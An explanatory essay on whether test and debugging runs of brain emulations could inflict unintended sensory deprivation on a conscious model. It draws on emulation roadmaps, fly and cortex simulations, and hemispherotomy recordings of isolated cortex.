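# Test Runs of Brain Emulations and the Risk of Unintended Sensory Deprivation

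## What development runs of a brain emulation involve

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the internal causal dynamics of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. To make one, researchers would record a brain's activity, scan its preserved structure, build a model of its neurons and their connections, and run that model on a computer. Parts of this already work for worms and flies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places mouse and human emulation at the proof-of-concept stage.

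An emulation is unlikely to work the first time, so its makers would start it, find faults, change it and start it again, perhaps thousands of times. A development run is any execution of all or part of an emulation to build, test, calibrate or debug it. Most such runs would give the model far less input than a living brain gets from its senses and body. If such a model were conscious, its makers might subject it to sensory deprivation without intending to, and perhaps without noticing.

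In a simple development run, a laboratory might test whether the neurons in its first model of a whole mammalian brain fire at plausible rates. An engineer starts the model with no eyes, ears or body attached, lets it run for a minute, saves the activity and shuts it down. The model receives no signals through the optic or auditory nerves, or from the skin, muscles or gut. Its neurons may still fire, because brains produce spontaneous activity, which continues without sensory input. The engineer ends up with a table of firing rates, but cannot tell from it whether there was a subject who experienced that minute as dark, silent and bodiless.

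### Emulation and simulation

The standard account of the difference comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results. They make this exact in a footnote. Let a brain have a state x that changes by a rule f under input I, and let g turn the state into output O:

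x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same series of inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Sandberg and Bostrom then relax the definition because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model would track one exactly for long. They suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

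Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

An engineer can set the input I in the equation to zero and the rule still updates the state, so an emulation without input is still an emulation. It should then do roughly what the original brain would do if someone cut every nerve leading into it. If something in a brain's causal workings makes isolation unpleasant, a good enough copy of those workings includes it, so deprivation is a more serious worry for emulations than for software that merely talks like a person. Whether the copy feels anything is a separate question. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "mind emulation" for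 a model that produces subjective mental states, and they decline to examine when a model would qualify.

An emulation's outward behaviour is a poor guide to whether the brain model is faithful or whether something is wrong with it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked like a fly. But all the learning took place in the translating network, and the researchers point out that a randomly connected network could have worked equally well in place of the worm model. Lifelike movement therefore doesn't show that a brain model is faithful. Stillness in a model with no body is also no evidence that nothing is wrong, because the model cannot flinch or cry out.

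### The parts of a full system, and its clock

Sandberg and Bostrom divide a working system into a brain model, a body simulator and an environment simulator. The brain model sends out motor signals. The body simulator turns them into movement, the environment simulator calculates how the movement changes the surroundings, and new sensory signals travel back to the brain model. A robot can replace the simulated body. Control software allocates computing power, collects diagnostic data and keeps backups.

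The body supplies the brain with sensations such as sight and touch, and also with a chemical environment of nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. People notice most of these chemicals only when they produce something like hunger or thirst. A developer who leaves out the body must still set values for these inputs. The obvious choice is to hold each one constant, although they are never constant in a living brain.

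Model time is the time that passes for the simulated neurons, as opposed to the time on the laboratory clock. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a network of 22 million neurons in which one second of neural activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. At that ratio, the engineer's run of one minute of model time would take about four days to compute. Linssen and Koene (2025), however, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that, with enough computing power, operators could run an emulation at almost any multiple of real time. At a thousand times real time, an emulation left running over a one-hour lunch would go through nearly six weeks of model time.

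If the emulation has a mind, only model time can matter to it, because slowing the computer delays every process in the model equally, including whatever process tracks time.

### Kinds of development run

Developers would test parts of a brain before emulating a whole one. Sandberg and Bostrom count "partial brain emulations", models of a subsystem or a small volume, among the useful milestones. But a patch of cortex on its own lacks connections to the rest of the brain as well as to the senses. Modellers commonly compensate with background drive, which is artificial and usually random input that stands in for the missing connections and keeps the neurons active. This input can keep firing rates normal without carrying information about anything.

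In an open-loop run, the engineer fixes the inputs in advance or leaves them out, and the model's outputs have no effect on what it receives. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest recording the signals in a living animal's or person's nerves and playing them to the model. A recording repeats exactly, so developers can compare variants of one emulation on identical input. Such input could be quite rich, but it does not respond to the model's actions. If the model sends a command to turn its eyes, the picture does not shift.

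A free run has no stimuli. Linssen and Koene say a test battery should cover spontaneous activity as well as responses to stimuli. Their measures include the firing levels of groups of neurons, the intervals between spikes, and how closely neurons fire in step. A developer can calculate all of these from the spike record before anyone has built a body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two checks. One compares the model's activity with brain recordings that researchers kept out of the fitting, which also requires no body, while the other requires a simulated or robotic one. Developers will probably do most of the tests that need no body first, since they are easier.

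Even when an emulation is given a body, the body is likely to be crude. In a closed-loop run, the model's outputs move a body and so change its next inputs. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly-brain model and a simulated fly body that exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The brain model receives input from only a small subset of a fly's senses. This includes signals from a model of the visual system, but the company calls them somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does. The team chose by hand how strongly a given stimulus should drive a given neuron. The developers who connected a worm-brain model to a fly's body routed signals about leg and body angles to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, regardless of what those neurons normally detect. A closed loop can therefore replace missing input with wrong input,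 and it is far from obvious that a conscious subject would prefer that.

Developers may also interrupt a run or repeat it. To find a fault, a programmer may halt the model after every update and inspect its variables before letting it continue, so that an afternoon's work covers a few milliseconds of model time. A moving environment would get in the way, so the programmer would probably disconnect it. In a parameter sweep, developers run the same short stretch many times with different settings. Linssen and Koene give the example of time steps that are too long, which make neurons fire in an artificial synchrony. This synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, so developers have to run the model with some steps that are too long to find out which are short enough.

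Sandberg and Bostrom similarly propose, on a larger scale, building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and then finding out how far one can depart from it before noticeable effects occur. This is a sensible way to learn which biological details matter, but it means developers would deliberately degrade the model until it malfunctioned.

Finally, a developer can save a checkpoint, a stored state of the model, and start any number of runs from it. If the checkpoint comes from a run without input, each new run begins in the state that run had reached. Developers can combine these practices, and a sweep of a thousand free runs from one checkpoint would be an ordinary week's work.

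Input is scarce partly because researchers still do not know many of the parameters that govern how a nervous system and a body connect, even in the fly, as Brunton and colleagues stress. Less input also makes many tests cleaner. Computing demands do not explain the shortage, since Sandberg and Bostrom expect the body and environment to need only a small fraction of the brain model's computation.

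### What the 2008 roadmap expects of bodies and environments

Sandberg and Bostrom write that an entry-level emulation need not accommodate all the original senses or provide a fully natural experience of having a body. At that stage, it needs a body, a world and communication only to the extent that they keep the brain working in the short term. They become important over longer periods, especially for human minds, because sensory or motor deprivation appears to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits "within a few days time". Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 paper by Zubek and MacNeill for this claim.

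That is a thin basis for a time limit, because it is one sentence with one citation and concerns lost abilities rather than distress. Nobody knows whether a figure of days carries over to a brain model with no body. Volunteers in deprivation experiments still breathe, feel their own weight and have a heartbeat, and the model has none of this. If the figure does carry over, it is reassuring, since most of the neural simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed covered a few seconds of model time.

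They also distinguish adequate environments and bodies from convincing ones. An adequate environment gives the emulation enough input to activate it and let it interact, so that developers can evaluate its state and function. A convincing environment is hard or impossible for the emulated being to tell from reality. Video-game engines, or virtual worlds such as Second Life, might already be adequate for testing and development, although they offer little beyond sight and sound. Convincing environments might be necessary only where the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals is at stake. A human could perhaps adapt to an adequate environment, they write, but would probably find it confining or unstimulating.

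The roadmap assigns the poorer environment to the testing phase and predicts that a human mind would find it poor. It does not discuss whether a test could last long enough for this to matter. The omission is deliberate, because participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap avoided ethics and the theory of mind, which they thought would be easier to discuss once people understood the brain better.

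Sandberg and Bostrom show the same priorities when they discuss the spinal cord. If developers scan only the brain and attach a generic cord, the emulation might need months of subjective time to adapt, and its simulated body would be essentially paralysed meanwhile. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a limit on the emulation's usefulness. They also note that including the cord would add almost nothing to the work, because it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain. Developers could therefore spare the emulation this risk of paralysis with little extra work.

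### Four conditions

No published work appears to be devoted to sensory deprivation in development runs, but several sources discuss related problems. In Daily Maverick (2025), the neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev notes that people regard sensory deprivation as a form of torture and infers that an uploaded mind would need exceptionally accurate simulated senses. An article in The Conversation reaches a similar conclusion from Donald Hebb's deprivation experiments. Both articles are about finished uploads. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the ethics of the whole approach and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of".

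The technical literature mostly does not discuss the matter. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude ethics and consciousness from their survey, much as the 2007 workshop did. Linssen and Koene, however, call for clear liability when an emulation is defective from the start or is damaged by running for a long time at too low a fidelity. They also imagine a suffering emulation asking its operator to end the simulation, but a brain model without a body or any other output could not ask. The philosophical side has begun to get attention too. *From Structure to Self* (Koene 2025), a paper for a workshop in Stockholm, presents the philosophy of mind as the key to brain emulation.

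The case therefore has to come from nearby evidence, and it helps to be clear about what that evidence must establish. A run inflicts deprivation only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone is conscious. The model, or some part of it, has experiences.
2. Activity continues while the input that the brain's circuits would normally receive is missing.
3. The resulting state is bad for the subject. Its valence, meaning its pleasantness or unpleasantness, is negative.
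4. The state lasts long enough, in model time, to matter.

A run that fails any one of these conditions is harmless in this respect. A test of a few hundred spinal neurons very probably fails the first. A model whose activity stops when its input stops fails the second, and one whose subject experiences something like a pleasant dream fails the third. The fourth depends on the third, because two seconds of terror matter even if two seconds of mild boredom don't.

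The chance that all four conditions hold can be no greater than the chance of the least likely one. Even if the combined chance is small for each run, a large sweep may include harmful runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory gives the first condition a 10 per cent chance and each of the others a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance of harm is then 1.25 per cent for a single run, and the expected number of harmful runs in a sweep of a thousand is 12.5. The runs are not independent, however, because they share a model. If that model cannot be conscious, all thousand are harmless, but if it can, a large share of them may be harmful.

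Nobody can yet measure the first condition directly in software. The second is much easier to study, because anyone with a brain model can turn off its input and count the spikes.

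## What existing brain simulations do without input

Existing brain simulations behave differently when their input is turned off. The best-known model of a whole fly brain produces no spikes. Neurons in large models of mammalian cortex generally keep firing, and in at least one of these models the modellers supply noise to make them fire. An engineer could honestly log both kinds of run as having no input, although only the cortical models have activity that deprivation could affect.

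### A fly brain that is silent at rest

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the fly model from a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. They treat each neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It works somewhat like a leaking bucket that tips over when it is full: input raises the neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks away again, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and starts afresh. Each neuron i has a voltage v and a synaptic input g, which change as follows:

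dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

When another neuron j fires, g_i jumps by w_ji after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts. The constant T (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage leaks back towards rest, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how fast the input fades. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The voltage then returns to −52 millivolts, and the neuron cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

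The jump w_ji equals the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i multiplied by a constant, W_syn, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory. The team set W_syn, the model's only free parameter, to 0.275 millivolts because at that value a 100 Hz signal from the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding motor neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Everything else came from earlier measurements and models, the connectome, or predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases.

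Without a stimulus, a network that starts with every voltage at rest and every g at zero stays in that state, because both rates of change are zero. Small disturbances die out. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise 7 millivolts for it to fire, and with these constants roughly 160 excitatory synapses would have to act on it at the same instant to raise it that far. The modellers therefore built in the baseline firing rate of 0 Hz as an assumption rather than discovering it by running the model.

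To get any activity, the researchers sent random spikes into chosen sensory neurons. Each experiment consisted of 30 runs of one second of model time, and each run took about five minutes on one processor thread. Of the model's 127,400 neurons, 45 responded when the sugar-sensing neurons fired at 10 Hz and 455 when they fired at 200 Hz. A neuron counted as responding if it fired at all, so even the strongest sugar signal left more than 99.6 per cent of the model's neurons silent.

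Without stimulation, the computer can keep updating the fly model's 127,400 voltages, but their values don't change. Such a run lacks continuing activity, the second condition for deprivation. That rules out deprivation whether or not a fly model could be conscious, unless a network can be conscious without firing, as some theories allow. A developer could test separately whether some loop of neurons keeps exciting itself after a stimulus ends by stopping the sugar signal halfway through a run.

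The silence is a simplification, though, and it caused at least one error. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, the feeding tube, but activating it in the model did not. Phantom is probably inhibitory and has many synapses onto Scapula, which is probably inhibitory too. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in the living fly Phantom inhibits Scapula, which allows a third neuron to initiate feeding. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. They conclude that the model may poorly simulate any circuit in which neurons continually inhibit one another at rest.

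Unlike today's fly model, a living fly's brain is active even without input. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some of a fly's sensory neurons fire spontaneously once or twice a second, and they estimate from the brain's oxygen consumption that its neurons could average at most about 4 Hz. In 2025 they noted that nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron at least as active as it is at rest. They list such a model as a worthwhile project, since sensory signals ought to arrive in a network that is already active. The current model's silence makes it easy to rule out deprivation, but it is a defect that researchers will try to remove from later models.

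### Background drive in models of cortex

The Blue Brain Project, which modelled rat cortex in great biophysical detail, had to deal with the problem of rest much earlier. Its most significant recent model, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, represents 36 cubic millimetres of the cortex that handles touch, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. In a living rat, those neurons would also receive many synapses from cells outside the region. The model leaves those cells out, so the team injects a fluctuating electrical conductance into the neurons' cell bodies to make up for the missing excitation. They calibrated the model until its spontaneous activity was comparable to that of a living animal, with different settings for awake and anaesthetised animals.

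Modellers of smaller cortical circuits often deliver this background drive as random spike trains, which represent input from the rest of the brain. The random spikes in the fly model have much the same mathematics, but they represent the taste of sugar.

In a model like Blue Brain's, "no input" can mean removing only the simulated sensory signal or removing the background noise as well. The team imitated the movement of a rat's whisker by injecting current into the neurons that carry signals from the thalamus to the cortex. If they leave out this signal but keep the noise, the simulated cortex continues to fire at roughly natural rates. If they also remove the noise, firing should fall and may stop, depending on how strongly the neurons excite one another. Living cortex cut off from its inputs does not always stop firing, so a faithful model might not either.

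Developers have several reasons to add the drive. Without it, neurons that have lost most of their excitation would sit far below threshold, and comparing the simulation with recordings from a living animal would be pointless. Inhibition would also be invisible, as it was with Phantom. Engineers who mainly want to test a supercomputer also need an active network, because much of the computing work is delivering spikes. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a platform for simulating the human brain, therefore lists the firing rates of earlier simulations alongside their speeds. One rat-scale network of 58 million neurons averaged 7.2 Hz and took 65 seconds to compute one second of model time. For a model of cat visual cortex, the slowdown was about 643-fold for each hertz of average firing rate.

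Human-scale models are also active. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. Its developers compared its resting firing rates with experimental data before testing whether it could reproduce a reflex eye movement. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a run of the *Digital Twin Brain* platform with 86 billion neurons, at firing rates of 7, 15 and 30 Hz, in which simulating one minute took between one and two hours. Neither model emulates a particular person's brain, because the wiring of the first follows statistical rules and that of the second comes from brain scans far too coarse to show a synapse. But both meet the condition of continuing activity, which the much more faithful fly model does not.

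In 2025 a team simulated the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses, cites this simulation among earlier work. A developer who wanted to know whether such a model is active without input would have to check its background drive and the excitability of its cells, since neither can be inferred from the number of neurons.

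The drive matters morally because it keeps the model from falling silent, and silence would protect it. It also hides the lack of sensory input, because the firing rates look healthy even though the noise carries no information. If a developer sets the drive so that an isolated cortex matches recordings from awake animals, they have chosen the available setting most like wakefulness for a model that senses nothing. Matching those recordings is good practice in neuroscience, but it could also accidentally create the kind of sensory deprivation that is cause for worry.

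However, the drive gives developers control that no experimenter has over a living brain. They can turn it down between tests or set it to the values that represent anaesthesia. A patch of cortex with inferred wiring is also far from an obvious candidate for a subject of experience. The concern will be greater when someone applies the same routine method to a model of an entire brain.

### The embodied fly and the game demonstrations

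In a video that Eon Systems showed in March 2026, its embodied fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and then eats. The fly's brain is mainly the silent model of 2024, whose first author, Philip Shiu, is now the company's head of engineering. According to Eon Systems, contact with virtual sugar activates the model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The team reads out a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. A real fly has more than a thousand of them. Their signals steer controllers that the developers had already trained to imitate a walking fly. The simulation largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

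The announcement, as reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, calls the earlier model "a brain without a body". That model did nothing until someone stimulated it, so giving it a body did not relieve any deprivation. If anything, the body created the activity that one might worry about, since the virtual world now supplies a stream of stimuli. The company mentions no added spontaneous activity, so disconnecting the body would presumably silence the spiking part of the brain again, which makes the disembodied state safer for this particular model.

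The units in the model that supplies Eon's fly with visual signals never spike. They pass on graded signals, which vary continuously, as many neurons in a real worm do. Spike counts don't measure this activity, so a developer who wants to confirm that such a model is at rest has to check the voltages too.

Other researchers doubted how much of the fly's behaviour came from its brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objects that a fly driven by a random network might walk just as well as Eon's, a problem the worm-brained fly had already illustrated. Shiu partly agrees. He accepts that the result is not a full copy of a fly and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

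Public interest grew in September 2026, after the Janelia research campus, with help from Google, released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which earlier whole-brain maps lacked. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 166,000 neurons in the male nervous system, including 33,000 in the cord. With the brain and cord in one map, hobbyists could try to trace signals from the senses through the brain and out towards the muscles.

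Existing brain simulations have mostly played games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault describes virtual flies that appeared to slice blocks in time to music, run the shooting game Doom, play Minecraft and control a robot. Someone set one up as a cryptocurrency trader. Some onlookers found this disturbing, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly.

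Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The music game's creator admitted overtraining the system on a single track, and the system makes little use of what the fly "sees". Other projects put a very flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome irrelevant. A connectome also gives only the number of synapses between two neurons, not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells.

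This is a convincing case that the flies are not uploads. It also removes the main reason for the unease, which was that the flies seemed to be doing things. If a trained controller does the playing, then the playing is not evidence of a fly-like mind.

The case against consciousness is weaker, because experience may not require a working loop between sensation and movement. A dreaming person has no working loop either. Someone worried about deprivation should be looking for an active brain model with its loop cut. Mineault is still very probably right that these flies are not conscious. Those built by the 2024 method consist of identical, highly simplified neurons with no activity of their own. But a developer could not use his argument to rule out consciousness in a detailed mammalian model that fires at rest.

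### How far each species has come

The table draws on a late 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, who count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. The 2024 fly model just qualifies, with about 91 per cent of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapse-level wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, from about ten individuals | 136 detailed neurons move a simulated body in a closed loop |
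| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | single circuits; a simulated fish that holds its place in a current |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | whole brain, silent at rest |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | active patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons proofread | networks of human size with inferred wiring |

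Mice and humans, the animals that most people would regard as likelier to be conscious, have the least faithful models, and these are also the models that modellers keep active. Present models therefore tend to lack either fidelity or activity. An accurate and spontaneously active model of a mammalian brain would cause the most concern, but none exists yet. According to the survey, progress will probably come from validated emulations of small animals, which would teach researchers how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Researchers would then apply those rules to mammals. If that works, the same mammalian model could be both accurate and active.

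"No input" has a different meaning for some models in the survey. One group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, then had them forecast how a worm's neural activity would continue, with no sensory signals included. The forecasts stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Such a network produces plausible spontaneous activity by extrapolating from recordings, without reproducing the causes of that activity in the worm. It is a simulation, and its output is weak evidence that its internal processes resemble those of a worm.

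The summary leaflet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they are strong on connectivity and weak on behavioural validation. So developers have rarely needed their models to produce behaviour so far, but they will if anyone claims to have emulated a particular individual.

### Which tests need an awake, behaving model

Linssen and Koene divide the tests for an emulation into two groups. The first covers the dynamics of the network, including firing rates, synchrony, correlations between neurons over different timescales, repeating spike patterns, and the complexity of the network's response to a stimulus. A developer can do all of these tests in a free run or a brief open-loop run. None requires the model to be awake, except in the sense that its activity may have to match recordings from an awake animal.

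Researchers can learn a lot from testing a brain simulation without a body. Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions of their fly model against experiments, many of them on living flies, and 91 per cent were correct. The figure falls to 84 per cent excluding one large screen in which most of the cell types had no effect on the proboscis. They also shuffled the connection strengths at random. A sugar signal activated the feeding motor neuron in every simulation with the true connectome, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. This is good evidence that the real wiring matters, and the team obtained it from one-second runs without a body.

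The second group consists of cognitive and behavioural tests. Linssen and Koene mention mazes, peg boards, playing an instrument, retelling a story and recalling personal memories. In an N-back task, the subject watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter shown a fixed number of steps earlier. An emulation that takes this test has to see the letters, understand the instructions, remember both and press something. It must be awake, at least in the functional sense, and in a closed loop with an adequate environment for minutes at a time.

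The boundary between the groups is somewhat blurred. Linssen and Koene note that modellers have used visual acuity tests to compare a detailed version of a primary visual cortex model with a simplified one, even though acuity seems to require a subject who can see. The same method might work for other sensory abilities, where a researcher can read the answer from the neurons' activity. It would not work for story retelling, since nobody can yet read the meaning of spiking data in general.

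A developer who never ran a model awake could establish that its circuits behave like brain tissue, but not that it remembers its childhood or can plan. Validation will eventually require runs in which the model is as awake as its developers can make it. Developers can choose how much to learn before those runs. If a model fires in artificial synchrony, for example, it has already failed, and there is no reason to test its memory.

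Linssen and Koene suggest that an uploaded person might take the first battery of tests directly after the procedure, under well-defined conditions, because the person's goals and personality are likely to shift afterwards and spoil the comparison with the original. This reasoning is sound for measurement, but it would place the most demanding tests at the start, when the makers know least about what is wrong with the emulation and when its body and environment may be at their crudest.

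Early human runs may be too short for any of this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on forecasts for the technology, notes that experts who give dates for human brain emulation generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds. It estimates that running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, which would discourage anyone from leaving it idle. A few seconds is long enough to produce a table of firing rates and to run some of the tests of the network's response to a stimulus, but too short for an N-back task. On these forecasts, the first human emulations would only undergo the kind of run that needs the least input.

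None of these tests can show that a subject of experience is present. Even a close match to recordings from an awake animal would not show this, because quite different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity. Linssen and Koene report that there is no agreement on which capacity would give an emulation moral status, and they regard passing even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for fidelity.

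They do mention functional tests from research on consciousness, such as whether a subject understands a film. These come closer to the question, but they only work if the subject can watch the film and show that it has understood. A model with no eyes and no way to answer will fail them whether or not it is conscious.

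## Recordings from living cortex cut off from senses and body

The closest biological counterpart to an input-free run is human cortex that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain but left alive in the skull. An Italian team recorded such cortex in ten awake children and found slow waves like those of deep sleep. If a disconnected emulation also produced these waves, its input-free runs would be less worrying, since people woken from deep sleep often report no experience. But the slow waves seem to depend on features of living tissue that an emulation may lack or that its developers may override.

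### Islands of awareness

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) asked whether brain tissue could stay conscious with no connection to senses or muscles. They define an island of awareness as a conscious stream whose contents do not depend on sensory input from the outside world or the body, and which cannot affect movement. Dreamers and paralysed patients do not qualify, because their brains keep some capacity to reconnect. Many of them later describe what they experienced, which is how scientists know they were conscious.

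An emulation in a free run falls somewhere in between, because developers who saved a checkpoint when the run ended could later attach a body and ask the emulation what it remembers.

Bayne and colleagues discuss three candidates: whole brains outside the body, laboratory-grown neural tissue (cerebral organoids), and the disconnected hemisphere of a person who has had a hemispherotomy. This operation treats children with severe epilepsy that starts in one damaged hemisphere and does not respond to drugs. The surgeon cuts that hemisphere's links to the opposite hemisphere, the brainstem and deep structures such as the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. The hemisphere stays in place with its blood supply, but its seizures can no longer spread. Surgeons now prefer this to removing the hemisphere, which causes more complications.

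The disconnected hemisphere is almost completely isolated. In some patients it might still receive smells through a surviving path from the olfactory bulb, and Bayne and colleagues mention that a few fibres may remain through the hypothalamus and the optic chiasm. The child is plainly conscious after the operation because of the other hemisphere, but the disconnected one can't hear or answer questions.

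### Slow waves in awake children

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues examined electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) of ten children who had surgery in Milan. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child had one recording in the year before the operation and another 7 to 35 months after it. The children lay awake, opening and closing their eyes, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. A neurologist discarded every stretch with signs of epileptic discharge, which left about 4 to 13 minutes per recording.

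After surgery, the disconnected cortex produced more slow-wave activity (0.5 to 2 Hz) in all ten children. In healthy children, slow waves are typical of deep sleep. The increase in the opposite hemisphere was not statistically significant.

The team's more sensitive measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of an EEG falls as frequency rises. Power S at frequency f roughly follows

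S(f) = c · f^β, so that log S(f) = log c + β · log f

where c is a constant and β is the exponent. On logarithmic axes the spectrum is close to a straight line with slope β. To find it, Colombo and colleagues split each recording into overlapping three-second windows, calculated the power at each frequency and averaged the results. They then fitted a line between 0.5 and 20 Hz, dropped the frequencies at which a distinct rhythm stood out above it, and fitted the line again. With an exponent of −1, activity at 10 Hz has a tenth of the power of activity at 1 Hz. With an exponent of −3, it has a thousandth. A more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates.

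The slope suits damaged brains because it depends less on how much tissue is left than raw power does. Earlier studies also validated it on people dreaming under the anaesthetic ketamine and on patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. A steep slope therefore doesn't simply show that someone is cut off from the world.

In every child the exponent of the disconnected cortex became more negative after surgery. The team compared the values with those of 44 healthy children recorded awake and during a nap. Values from the connected hemisphere were near the lower end of the waking range. Those from the disconnected cortex were between the values for N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Nine of the ten values were outside the waking range, and the tenth was lower than all but one of the healthy children's waking values. Previous studies had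 found similar exponents under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state.

The pattern resembled ordinary sleep, but it lacked spindles, the short bursts of faster rhythm that the thalamus generates, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's.

The connected hemisphere is a good control because the operation also cut all its links to the disconnected one. Its activity still looked like wakefulness, so Colombo and colleagues conclude that losing input from below the cortex is the main cause of the slow waves.

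This tissue was damaged, and even before surgery its exponent was closer to that of light sleep than to that of full wakefulness. But disease alone cannot explain why all ten exponents fell after the operation. The study did not record sleep, so it does not show whether the disconnected cortex has any sleep-wake cycle of its own.

### Networks that survive disconnection

Brain scans of other patients, however, raise the question of whether a disconnected hemisphere could have experiences. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In a resting person, activity in certain sets of regions rises and falls together. The best known is the default-mode network, which is more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. If this network survives in a disconnected hemisphere, one might wonder whether someone is daydreaming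 there.

*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of two boys, aged 17 and 4, about three years after surgery. Activity in the two hemispheres was almost uncorrelated. Average blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere was 37 per cent of the healthy average in the older boy and 76 per cent in the younger, but the default-mode network and five others were still recognisable there.

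The team then tested the older boy's hemispheres with a classifier they had trained to separate patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some purposeful responses, from patients in a vegetative state, who show only reflexes. It gave the disconnected hemisphere a 0.65 probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group. Later work has cited this as a match with the minimally conscious state, but Blauwblomme and colleagues describe the hemisphere as closer to the vegetative group.

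The result for the connected hemisphere is a reason not to rely on either description. The classifier had only two categories, and neither fitted the patient. It put his connected hemisphere in the minimally conscious group with a probability of 0.96, although he attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages.

In a larger study from Bonn, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy controls. Only eight patients had a disconnected hemisphere intact enough to analyse. In those eight, activity in a region at the back of the default-mode network still correlated with activity in one at the front, about as strongly as in the controls. In healthy people the network also tends to quieten when certain other areas become active, and this tendency was significantly weaker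 in the disconnected hemispheres. Two patients had also been scanned before the operation, and in both, a single network spanning the brain had split into two.

Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. They add that if these hemispheres are conscious, the missing opposition suggests that their level of consciousness may be reduced. According to Colombo and colleagues, an earlier version of the Bonn work interpreted the surviving networks as a possible island of awareness.

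Even the more cautious claim is open to dispute. Colombo and colleagues cite studies in which resting networks persisted in coma, general anaesthesia and deep sleep, and others in which psychedelic drugs disrupted the networks while people had vivid experiences. If both findings are right, the default-mode network is not sufficient for consciousness and may not be necessary for it.

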